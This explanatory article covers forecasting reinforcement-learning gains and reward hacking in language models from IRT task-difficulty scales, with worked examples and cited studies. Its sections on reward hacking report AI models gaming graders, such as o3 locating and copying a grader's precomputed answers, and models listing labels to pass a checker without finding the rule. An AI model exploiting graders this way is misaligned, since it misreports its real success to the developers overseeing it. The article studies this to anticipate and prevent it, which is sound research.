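# Forecasting reinforcement learning gains and reward hacking from task difficulty

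## What is being forecast, and what counts as a success

Latent-difficulty models estimate how hard a task is from records of who solved it, without hand ratings. The main family, item response theory (IRT), comes from educational testing. It places test takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale, and the more a test taker's ability exceeds a question's difficulty, the more likely a correct answer is. Researchers now fit the same models to language models and the tasks in AI benchmarks. Developers put most of their reasoning models through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This improves performance greatly on some tasks and hardly at all on others, and sometimes it teaches the model to cheat. Researchers have only fairly recently begun to ask whether a difficulty scale can forecast these outcomes for individual tasks.

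Suppose a developer has a table showing which of five hundred programming tasks each of forty models has solved, and is about to train the newest model with reinforcement learning. That model currently fixes a date-parsing bug (task A) in 80% of its attempts and speeds up a slow sorting routine (task B) in 20%. It has never repaired a certain broken compiler (task C), and it can edit the files that test the compiler. The developer wants to forecast whether the model will improve more on A or on B, and by how much, and whether on C it will learn to repair the compiler or to edit the tests. With good forecasts, the developer could drop the tasks that will teach the model nothing and fix those it could pass without solving, before paying for the training run.

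### How the training works

The forecasts concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models. Earlier methods used a reward model, a second network that learns to imitate human preferences, and *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such functions, describes the two usual forms. A program either extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests.

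One step of training goes like this. The model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same task. The grader gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then compares each rollout with the rest of its group. In the widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the comparison is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

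and the update makes the behaviour in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable, and the behaviour in the others less so. Suppose the model tries task B eight times and succeeds twice. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. On a task with a 1% chance of success per attempt, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time.

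The formula also has no term for how a rollout earned its reward. GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment on arithmetic problems in which the grader wrongly rewarded the keyword "python". The model's true pass rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a grader without the flaw. Training did not spread the exploit when the flaw gave a reward only half the time, so a loophole has to earn more reward than solving the problems correctly before training spreads it.

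### Pass rate, gain and reward hacking

A model's pass rate on a task, also written pass@1, is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Two tasks that a model rarely solves in one attempt can differ greatly in how likely it is to solve them over many attempts. Yang (2026), in *When PASS@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, calculates that a task with a per-attempt success probability of p = 0.01 has a 0.92 chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, while at p = 0.0001 the chance is only 0.025.

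Gain is the pass rate after training minus the pass rate before it, on the same task. If task B goes from 20% to 30%, its gain is 10 points. The definition has to use pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, because training can move it in the opposite direction from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yang compared four models with their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) on 1,060 competition problems. Two of the trained models, both with 1.5 billion parameters, beat their base models on single attempts but fell behind them at some point between about 10 and 60 attempts. The other two, which were larger, did not fall behind.

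Reward hacking means getting reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading without doing the intended task. A model can earn reward on a flawed task either by solving it honestly or by using the exploit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task with both routes, in which the model receives a 50-megabyte log and has to list the entries that meet certain conditions. The honest route takes roughly eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model needed only two calls to list the folder, find the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copy them.

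Thaman scores correctness and exploitation separately, so this run, in which the copied answers were right, counts as both a success and an exploit. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) puts every rollout into exactly one of three categories: correct, hacking or other. Hacking rates from the two works are therefore not interchangeable.

A model can also hack a task without tampering. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that pass the checker without doing the reasoning the task was meant to exercise. In one logic benchmark, models are supposed to work out a general rule, but the checker checks only the predicted labels. Gupta and Joshi report that one model listed labels instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

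All of this also applies to gain, because the pass rate in the training log is how often the grader gave reward. In one study in the same survey, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests. A forecast of gain therefore has to specify which grader will measure it. Unless a source indicates otherwise, the gain of interest is real improvement at the task, excluding any reward from exploiting the grader.

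### Level, gain and hacking are separate forecasts

The developer could ask where the model will end up on each task (its level), how far training will move it (its gain), or whether it will start to hack. People often treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second. Two tasks are enough to show the mistake:

| | Before | Forecast after | Actual after | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
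| Task A | 80% | 90% | 84% | +10 | +4 |
| Task B | 20% | 24% | 30% | +4 | +10 |

This forecast predicts level reasonably well, since it misses by only six points on each task and correctly puts A far above B. But it ranks the two tasks' gains in the wrong order, so a developer who used it to choose training tasks would choose the wrong one.

The same thing happens with real data. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, collected eighteen training runs on two small base models and asked how well signals available before training anticipate the result on each competition problem. The signals included the base model's pass rate, the probability it assigns to a correct solution, and the pass rate of a larger model. On problems the base models rarely solved, the signals captured 54% and 58% of the explainable variance in final accuracy, but only 30% and 24% of it in gain. (Explainable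 variance is the part of the variation on which repeated runs agree; the noise ceiling behind it comes up later, with the training runs themselves.)

The difference was larger among problems that one of the base models already solved more than half the time, where base pass rate had a correlation of 0.90 with final accuracy and −0.79 with gain. Much of that difference is arithmetic, since a problem with a 95% pass rate can gain at most five percentage points.

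*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that a base model's pass@k rises together with its pass@k after reinforcement learning, and suggests pass@k as an indicator, requiring little compute, of whether training will help. This result is encouraging, but it relates performance before training to performance after it, and does not show that pass@k predicts the gain. The same relationship would hold even if training added the same amount to every model, or nothing to any of them.

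A forecast that uses only the current pass rate must make the same prediction for two problems that start at the same rate, even if training affects them very differently. Yang found that a 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved each of two problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 14 of 128 attempts. After a long reinforcement learning run, the trained model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Sampling luck does not explain the difference. When Yang split the trained model's attempts into halves, the model solved the first problem 53 and 52 times out of 64, and the second zero times in both halves.

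Reward hacking needs a separate forecast, which often predicts when hacking will set in instead of a score. Deng and colleagues predict the hacking onset, the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. They found that a model that hacks more before training can take longer to reach that point, and that the same starting model reaches it at very different times when the order of tasks, the number of rollouts or the learning rate changes. A forecaster therefore needs to know the training recipe as well as which models solved which tasks.

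### Four tests, from easy to hard

Almost any method can reproduce the data it learned from, so evidence that it can forecast has to come from data it had not seen. Some tests on unseen data are much harder than others.

The easiest test is to hide some cells of a known table. If one model's result on task A is hidden in a table of 40 models and 500 tasks, the method still has that model's results on the other 499 tasks and the other 39 models' results on task A. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) did this with a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, using whole benchmark scores rather than results on single tasks, and recovered the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points.

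New tasks are harder to forecast because no model has tried them, so their difficulty has to be estimated without past results. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict difficulty from materials such as the task description, the test files and the reference solution. They evaluate new tasks from a familiar benchmark separately from tasks in a benchmark the method has never seen, and their predictions are worse on the unfamiliar benchmark.

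When a model is new, its row in the table of scores is empty or nearly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated their exercise for 27 models, each time using only models released earlier. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score for the new model to 4.8 with five. (The known scores count as perfectly predicted, which slightly lowers the second figure.) Some tests on "new" models or agents are easier than they sound. The "new agents" of Ge and colleagues are new pairings of a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, and the method has already seen both parts separately.

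Difficulty estimates can also fail when applied to another developer's models. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) fitted question difficulties on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three models from other families. A fixed subset of questions ranked them perfectly in five cases, but in roughly reverse order on both measures of TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. With only three models, one swap changes the ranking a lot, but nothing in the output indicated the failure. Choosing questions adaptively for each model worked better.

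The last test uses a model trained by a method that none of the models in the table went through. Developers face this case whenever a planned run departs from past practice. Only this test can fully show whether difficulty forecasts what training will do, because a scale that passes the other three may reflect only how models of one kind tend to rank.

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation tends to work for tasks that AI systems already perform at some minimal level. It works badly for tasks they cannot perform at all, and new methods keep making some of those tasks possible. As an example, Erdil cites a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which omits programming, mathematics and question answering. This is a general reason to doubt forecasts for tasks like C, which the developer's model has never solved, although the argument rests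 on history and does not test any difficulty scale.

### Scores and baselines

Three scores recur in this literature. The first, AUC (the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate), applies to yes-or-no outcomes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a model solves two tasks with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.4 and fails two with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2. The success has the higher forecast in three of the four possible success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

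Rank correlation is a similar measure for quantities such as gain. It compares the forecast order with the real one and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's correlation, the usual version, is 0.8 if a forecaster ranks four tasks 1, 2, 3, 4 by expected gain and their true ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4.

Both scores ignore the size of the forecasts, so halving every forecast changes neither score. Calibration measures whether the sizes are right. Among tasks with a forecast of 30%, the model should solve about 30%. A forecaster who gives ten tasks a 90% chance each is overconfident if the model solves only six, even if the tasks are ordered well. For gains, tasks with a forecast of +10 points should rise by about 10 points on average.

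*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart disease risk with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The model with the slightly higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold, it would have flagged 206 of every 1,000 men, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model. Similarly, a developer who keeps every task with a forecast gain above some cut-off could keep too many if the forecasts rank tasks well but overestimate gains.

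These scores mean little unless they are compared with a simple baseline on the same test. For gain, the obvious baseline is the current pass rate, which assumes that a model improves most on problems it is already close to solving. This is a weak baseline, since Duan found that its rank correlations with gain were only 0.19 and 0.29 on problems the base models rarely solved. For hacking onset, the baseline is the hacking rate before training, and for a series of frontier models, it is a straight line through past scores.

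Simple baselines can also be strong. Ge and colleagues tested predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. When they withheld tasks, using each agent's average success rate as the prediction gave an AUC of 0.72, and their best method reached 0.84. When they withheld agents instead, using each task's average solve rate gave 0.85.

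## Fitting a difficulty scale to benchmark results

A difficulty scale starts from a table with one row per model and one column per task. Each cell holds a 1 if the model solved the task and a 0 if it failed, or a pass rate if the model made several attempts. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a method for tables that mix yes-or-no results with fractional ones. If a model passed by cheating the grader, its cell still holds a 1, so the task looks easier than it is.

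The simplest way to turn the table into a scale is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), or Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch introduced in 1960. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty b, and the probability of success depends only on the gap between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability θ equals difficulty b, the model succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 88% when it is two units higher. The gap θ − b is the logarithm of the odds of success, so the units are called logits.

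### An example by hand

Suppose the developer's newest model and two older ones attempt each of four tasks 200 times. Tasks A, B and C are the date-parsing bug, the slow sorting routine and the broken compiler described earlier. Task D is between A and B in difficulty.

| | Task A | Task D | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Middle model | 50% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
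| Oldest model | 20% | 6% | 1.5% | 0% |

The newest model's odds of success are 4 to 1 on task A, 1 to 1 on D and 1 to 4 on B, so moving one task to the right divides the odds by 4. Moving down one model also divides them by 4, apart from rounding. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.4, so D is about 1.4 logits harder than A, B is about 1.4 logits harder than D, and each model is about 1.4 logits stronger than the next older one.

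If D's difficulty is set to 0, A's is −1.4 and B's is +1.4. The newest model then has an ability of 0, the middle one −1.4 and the oldest −2.8. These six numbers reproduce all nine cells for A, D and B. For example, the middle model is 2.8 logits below task B, so the formula gives it a 6% chance of solving that task. Task C can't be placed on the scale yet, because the odds of solving it are zero and zero has no logarithm.

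### Discrimination, guessing and the anchor

In the Rasch model, success rates climb equally steeply on every task. The two-parameter model (2PL) drops this assumption and gives each task a discrimination a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A model one logit above a task's difficulty succeeds 62% of the time if a is 0.5, and 88% if a is 2. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor c, the success rate of a model that can only guess:

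P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

On a multiple-choice question with four options, the floor c is about 0.25. The floor is hard to estimate because only wrong answers from weak test takers provide information about it. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) describes how estimates of such a floor can simply follow the prior, which is the analyst's assumption about plausible values before seeing the data.

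The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes researchers' disagreement about which statistical model to prefer. Followers of Rasch point out that under the 1PL, the number of tasks a model solves contains all the information in the table about its ability, and that a comparison of two models does not depend on which tasks they attempted. They would discard tasks that do not fit the 1PL. Others reply that real tasks differ in discrimination and that modeling this difference is better than discarding data.

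Evidence from AI benchmarks is mixed on whether to use the 1PL. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of eight benchmarks, which the 1PL cannot represent. Adding a guessing floor improved the fit on only one of the eight. But Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that the 1PL generalized best. They used each IRT model to pick informative questions from one language version of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, then ranked language models by their scores on the same questions in another language. The median correlation with the full benchmark's rankings was 0.88 when the questions were picked with the 1PL and 0.73 with the 3PL. The choice of IRT model hardly mattered on arithmetic problems. So the 2PL probably describes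 a given table of results better, but forecasters have some reason to stay with the 1PL because they have to apply difficulties to new conditions.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary in all of these models. Task D was given a difficulty of 0, but adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. In the 2PL the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations has no effect on the predictions. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention. They can make the difficulties sum to zero, as those of A, D and B do, or give the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

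A difficulty of 1.4 has no meaning outside the fit that produced it. If the developer refits the scale next year with stronger models and again sets the average ability to 0, every old task will seem to have become easier. Comparing the two fits requires tasks or models that appear in both.

### Estimation

Most tables have only one attempt per cell, which is too few to read the odds directly. Software instead estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that make the whole table most probable. Suppose a fourth model tries A, D and B once each, solves A and D, and fails B. If its ability were 0, the probability of this result would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. If its ability were 2.8, the probability would be only 0.18, because such a strong model would usually solve B. The probability is highest, at 0.40, when the ability is about 0.9, which is the maximum likelihood estimate.

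Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a model of given ability, success on one task is independent of success on another. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), this assumption can be doubtful for AI benchmarks. For instance, a model's results on ten bugs in the same codebase are probably not independent.

In practice the difficulties are unknown too. With 40 models and 500 tasks, the 2PL has 40 abilities and 1,000 task parameters to estimate from 20,000 cells. Joint maximum likelihood estimates them all at once, but each new model adds another unknown ability, so the errors in the task parameters need not vanish however many models one adds. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this by assuming a distribution of abilities, usually a bell curve, and averaging over it to estimate the task parameters first. Bayesian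 methods also put priors on the task parameters, which pull extreme estimates towards more typical values.

With enough models, the priors hardly matter. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted a 2PL to the results of 1,000 open models on 14,042 questions. When they split the models randomly into two halves and fitted each separately, the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.992. This checks only for sampling noise. The 1,000 models come from 50 combinations of base family and size, so both halves contain much the same kinds of models, and the difficulties might not hold for a new kind.

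With fewer models, priors make the estimates of discrimination more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192 models and fitted two halves of them separately. They took the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Without priors, 28% remained on one benchmark and 38% on another, compared with 68% and 76% with priors.

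### Single questions or whole benchmarks, one ability or several

An analyst can also fit the scale to whole-benchmark averages, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Averages are easier to obtain and less noisy than single results. But if A, D and B made up a benchmark, the table would shrink to scores of 50%, 25% and 9%, and the developer could not use it to choose between A and B. Forecasting gains on individual tasks therefore requires question-level data. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluation in general needs such data, because averages hide flaws that closer analysis could diagnose.

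A harder choice is how many abilities to give each model. With a single ability, training can only move a model up or down on all tasks together. If a run improves a model's mathematics and leaves its safety behaviour alone, the scale needs at least two. Multidimensional IRT allows this by making the log-odds of success a weighted sum:

log-odds = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ measure how much the task draws on each, and a larger d makes the task harder.

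*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, applies this method to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method used no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, but it recovered two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, every time the researchers repeated the analysis. Some benchmarks were related to these dimensions in unexpected ways. For example, scores on BBQ, a test of social bias usually considered a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and −0.06 with the safety dimension.

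BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of hidden answers, compared with 70% for a baseline that uses only the model's average on the benchmark. Predicting hidden answers is the easiest kind of test on unseen data. The baseline was slightly better at ranking models on hidden questions. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so these results may not hold for current ones.

More dimensions do not always help. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) got worse results with multidimensional models than with a separate one-dimensional scale for each benchmark. Paquin and Jain found that two abilities, one for science and one for non-science subjects, predicted hidden MMLU answers better than a single ability did, but the two had a correlation of 0.965. The right number of dimensions seems to depend mostly on how varied the tasks are. A developer can probably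 start with one dimension for five hundred programming tasks, but not for a mix of programming and refusals.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied a varied set of eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions, and their analysis of dimensions used the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they say they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three. One benchmark rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and models that did well on it tended to do badly on two benchmarks that reward refusal. Averaging such benchmarks into one safety score partly cancels out the behaviour they measure.

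### Fixed and adaptive question sets

Once the tasks have difficulties, a new model does not have to attempt all of them. In the 2PL, the information that a task provides about a model's ability is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

A task gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of success. With a = 1, task D gives 0.25 units of information about the newest model, A and B give 0.16 each, and a task the model always fails gives none. An analyst can use the formula to choose one fixed set of questions that works reasonably well for most models. Adaptive testing instead re-estimates the model's ability after every answer and picks the most informative question next.

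Fluid Benchmarking, a method by Hofmann and colleagues, chooses questions adaptively. They fitted 2PL models to results from 102 language models on six benchmarks, then followed six other models through pretraining. They checked how well a checkpoint's estimated rank on one benchmark matched its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten random questions and ordinary accuracy, the estimate was off by 20.0 ranks on average. Replacing accuracy with IRT ability reduced this to 14.1, and also choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, both changes together reduced the error only from 9.1 to 8.3. Adaptive choice also made the results much steadier from one checkpoint to the next.

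The safety benchmarks allow similar reductions in the number of questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 questions, one per factor, which together use less than 2% of the suite. Each test estimated unseen models' ability on its factor with less error than random questions did, although the difference for contextual harm was tiny (0.065 against 0.067). On three individual benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random choice was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

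A developer could use such tests to place each checkpoint on the scale with little compute during a training run. They do not help estimate the difficulties, because someone has to collect the full table of results first.

### Tasks that no model has solved

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every question on which all the models had the same result. This does not harm comparisons between the models, because such questions do not distinguish them. A developer planning a training run cannot do the same, because tasks that no model has solved are often the reason for the run.

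Task C shows what happens when they stay in the table. The three models failed it 600 times in total, and the probability of that result depends on the task's difficulty.

| Difficulty of task C | Probability of 600 failures |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 52% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 10 | 99% |

The probability of these failures keeps rising towards 100% as the assumed difficulty increases, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate. The failures make a difficulty of 4 implausible, but they can hardly distinguish 8 from 10 and cannot distinguish 10 from 100. The data therefore give only a rough lower bound. Adding a prior makes the estimate finite, but the prior then determines how far above that bound it falls.

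This is the main weakness of difficulty scales for forecasting. Suppose training raises the newest model's ability by 6 logits. The model will then solve task C half the time if the task's difficulty is 6, but only about 2% of the time if it is 10. The table is consistent with both difficulties, but the software will report only one estimate, to two decimal places.

*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks inside a game engine, has six tasks that no model solves. Their estimated difficulties are arbitrary and moved to about 11.8 under a looser prior. Their estimated discriminations are just as arbitrary, but all six tasks rank between 6th and 12th out of 84 on discrimination. They contain no information about differences between models, yet a reader of that ranking would take them for some of the most informative tasks in the benchmark. In Fluid Benchmarking, all questions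 that no model in the original table solved effectively get the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues note that a much stronger new model would quickly reach these questions, and the scale could not be used to rank them by difficulty. They recommend refitting regularly with newer models.

More attempts sometimes help. If each of the three models had tried task B only once, all three would have failed with 74% probability, and B would have looked as hopeless as C. With 200 attempts each, B has an ordinary difficulty. So it is worth trying a task more times with the strongest available model before treating it as unsolved. If those attempts also fail, further information about the task's difficulty must come from outside the table.

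### Few models and many tasks

Nobody knows the true task difficulties in a real benchmark, so it is hard to check whether a fit has recovered them. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulated data instead. They took task parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, treated them as the truth, and generated artificial tables of results from them under three IRT models. They then tested how well four estimation tools recovered the true values across 18,000 conditions. The tools were marginal maximum likelihood; Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many samples of plausible parameter values; variational inference, a faster approximation; and a neural network of the kind that *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) uses.

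Educational tests usually have thousands of test takers and far fewer questions, while AI benchmarks have many questions and few models. Jiang and colleagues found that classical estimators can become computationally infeasible on large benchmarks, and that scalable ones can give unreliable difficulties and rankings when there are few models or when abilities do not follow a bell curve. Abilities in AI tables often don't follow one because models come in clusters, such as a dozen variants of one open model and, after a gap, a few frontier systems. These results may be optimistic because the artificial tables in the study followed an IRT model exactly, which real tables do not.

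Similar models reduce the effective size of an already small table. Forty checkpoints of the same base model provide less information than forty independent models, and if they all have about the same ability, they solve none of the tasks well above that level. Even the 1,000 models that Paquin and Jain used include only 869 distinct checkpoints.

Some problems can be found before fitting a difficulty scale, and *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proposes four checks on the table of results. Two test whether too many models or tasks are close to 0% or 100%. The other two count inversions, such as a stronger model doing worse than a weaker one on a task, and flag the table if the rate exceeds 0.3. The developer with forty models and five hundred tasks should run checks like these, and should probably trust the broad order of the tasks more than the estimated difficulty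 of any single task.

### Does difficulty mean the same for every model?

A difficulty scale can only carry over from one group of models to another if each task keeps its difficulty, a property called invariance. A task without this property shows differential item functioning, which means that two models of equal ability have different chances of solving it because they belong to different groups. If older models need an ability of 1 to solve a task half the time and newer models need only 0, forecasts that use the old difficulty will underestimate how often the newer models solve it.

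Dhar and colleagues tested something similar with translations. They gave 102 models MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school mathematics problems, in 11 languages, and fitted a separate scale for each language. To line up the scales, they used the quarter of the problems whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. Then they checked which of the remaining problems were harder or easier than in English, beyond any general effect of the language.

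The difficulty of 34% to 63% of the tested MGSM problems shifted significantly, depending on the language, with an average of 48%. The mean shift was 1.14 logits, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 76% or 24%. These shifts occurred even though the mathematics in an MGSM problem is the same in Swahili as in English. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, 32% shifted on average. The same models took both versions, so the study compares versions of a task rather than groups of models.

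Reinforcement learning may change which tasks are harder than others for a model. A direct test would fit task difficulties to a set of base models and, separately, to their trained versions, then align the two scales and count the tasks whose difficulty changed. No such test seems to have been published, and it would need many models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, included 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and its analysis does not establish that groups of that size are large enough for separate difficulty estimates.

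The nearest evidence comes from *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares models released before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Its main data are 66 models' results on 1,055 competitive programming problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard. It estimates each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, then checks whether the newer models did better on the hard problems than that estimate predicted.

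The newer models did better on hard problems by about 0.40 logits, which raises their success rate from roughly 18% to 25%. So the scale is slightly distorted at the hard end. The size of the distortion is uncertain because the estimate assumes that hard problems discriminate between models as well as the others do, and a fit without this assumption was unstable. Leaving out OpenAI's models also reduces the uncorrected estimate from 0.45 to 0.15. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since 20 of the 52 newer models had no reasoning training and much else changed after September 2024.

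An average shift of 0.40 across 350 hard problems would be tolerable for many forecasts, but individual problems could move much further in either direction. Yang's two AIME problems from the previous section started at the same pass rate, and after reinforcement learning one had risen sharply while the other had fallen to zero. In a one-dimensional model with positive discriminations, a change in ability moves the chance of success in the same direction on every task, so no single change can produce both results, whatever the problems' difficulties. This is only one pair of problems, though, and nobody has yet counted how many others behave like it.

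## Estimating the difficulty of tasks that no model has tried

A fitted scale covers only the tasks in its table. A developer planning a training run usually also wants forecasts for other tasks, such as those newly written or still in draft. Running enough agents on those tasks to add them to the table is expensive. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running one agent (a model with its scaffold) through SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so running forty agents on its 500 tasks would cost $14,000 to $20,000.

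The developer could instead run only the newest model a few times on each new task. If the model sometimes succeeds, this gives a direct but rough estimate of its current pass rate. After eight attempts at a task with a true pass rate of 20%, for example, the standard error is 14 percentage points. The developer can't do this if the task can't be run yet, and learns little if all eight attempts fail.

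### Predicting difficulty from a task's files

Ge and colleagues first fit a one-parameter model to existing results, which gives every tried task a difficulty. They then train a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its weights small, to predict those difficulties from a numerical description of each task. For a new task, they apply the regression to its description and put the predicted difficulty and an agent's known ability into the usual formula.

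Part of the task's description is an embedding, a long list of numbers taken from a language model's internal state after it reads the task and its reference solution. The other part is a set of 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the problem statement, tests and solution and rates, for example, how much debugging the task needs and how complex the code change is. GPT-5.4 explores the repository as an agent and rates features such as how many files the fix is likely to touch.

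Suppose the regression used only two ratings, each from 1 to 5, and came out as

difficulty = −3.5 + 0.7 × solution complexity + 0.7 × debugging complexity

Task A, the date-parsing bug, has ratings of 1 and 2, which give a predicted difficulty of −1.4, the same as its fitted difficulty. A new task E, a memory leak that no model has tried, has ratings of 3 and 4, which give a predicted difficulty of 1.4. Task B has the same difficulty, so the newest model should solve task E in about 20% of attempts.

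To test the method on unseen tasks, Ge and colleagues hid a fifth of a benchmark's tasks at a time and predicted which agents would solve them. The baseline was again each agent's average success rate on the other tasks. The upper bound was an "oracle", an IRT model fitted with the hidden results included. The table shows the predictor's AUC as sources of information are added one at a time, starting with ratings only.

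| Benchmark | Baseline | Problem statement | + repository | + tests | + solution | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.833 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder bugs) | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making code faster) | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

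With all the files, the predictor beats the baseline on every benchmark but falls well short of the oracle. On GSO, the predictor does slightly worse than the baseline when it sees only the problem statement, and most of the improvement comes from adding the reference solution. This is a problem for forecasting because a task that nobody has solved may not have a reference solution. On Terminal-Bench, the rating model also saw the benchmark's easy, medium or hard label, which may explain why the predictor did so well there with the problem statement.

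These AUCs also somewhat overstate how useful the method is to a developer. The baseline has no information about individual tasks, so it scores above 0.5 only by distinguishing strong agents from weak ones. That doesn't help a developer who is training one model, because the baseline would rank all of that model's tasks equally. The improvement over the baseline, roughly 0.06 to 0.13, is better evidence that the method can order tasks, and an AUC calculated separately for each agent would be better evidence still.

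To test predictions on an unseen benchmark, Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth. On SWE-bench Pro, the best version reached 0.696, compared with 0.571 for the baseline and 0.913 for the oracle. On GSO, it reached 0.743, compared with 0.637 for the baseline and 0.912 for the oracle. Ratings alone did better than ratings combined with embeddings on both, perhaps because "debugging complexity" means much the same in any codebase, while embeddings pick up quirks of the training benchmarks. Ge and colleagues describe these predictions as a coarse first estimate. All four benchmarks involve programming or command-line work, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method would transfer to other kinds of tasks.

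### Separating the model from its scaffold

Training on several benchmarks at once requires agents that link them, and few agents appear on more than one leaderboard. Individual models and scaffolds overlap much more often. Ge and colleagues therefore split an agent's ability into two parts that add up:

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

If a model has an ability of 0.5 and a scaffold adds 0.4, the pair has a 38% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 1.4. The scaffold adds the same 0.4 to every other model's ability.

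This split allows predictions for a model and a scaffold that have never appeared together. For these pairs, the method reached an AUC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.852 for predicting from each task's average solve rate and 0.949 for the oracle. On Terminal-Bench it reached 0.923, compared with 0.839 for the average solve rate and 0.935 for the oracle. These scores are much higher than those for unseen tasks because other agents have already tried every task in the test.

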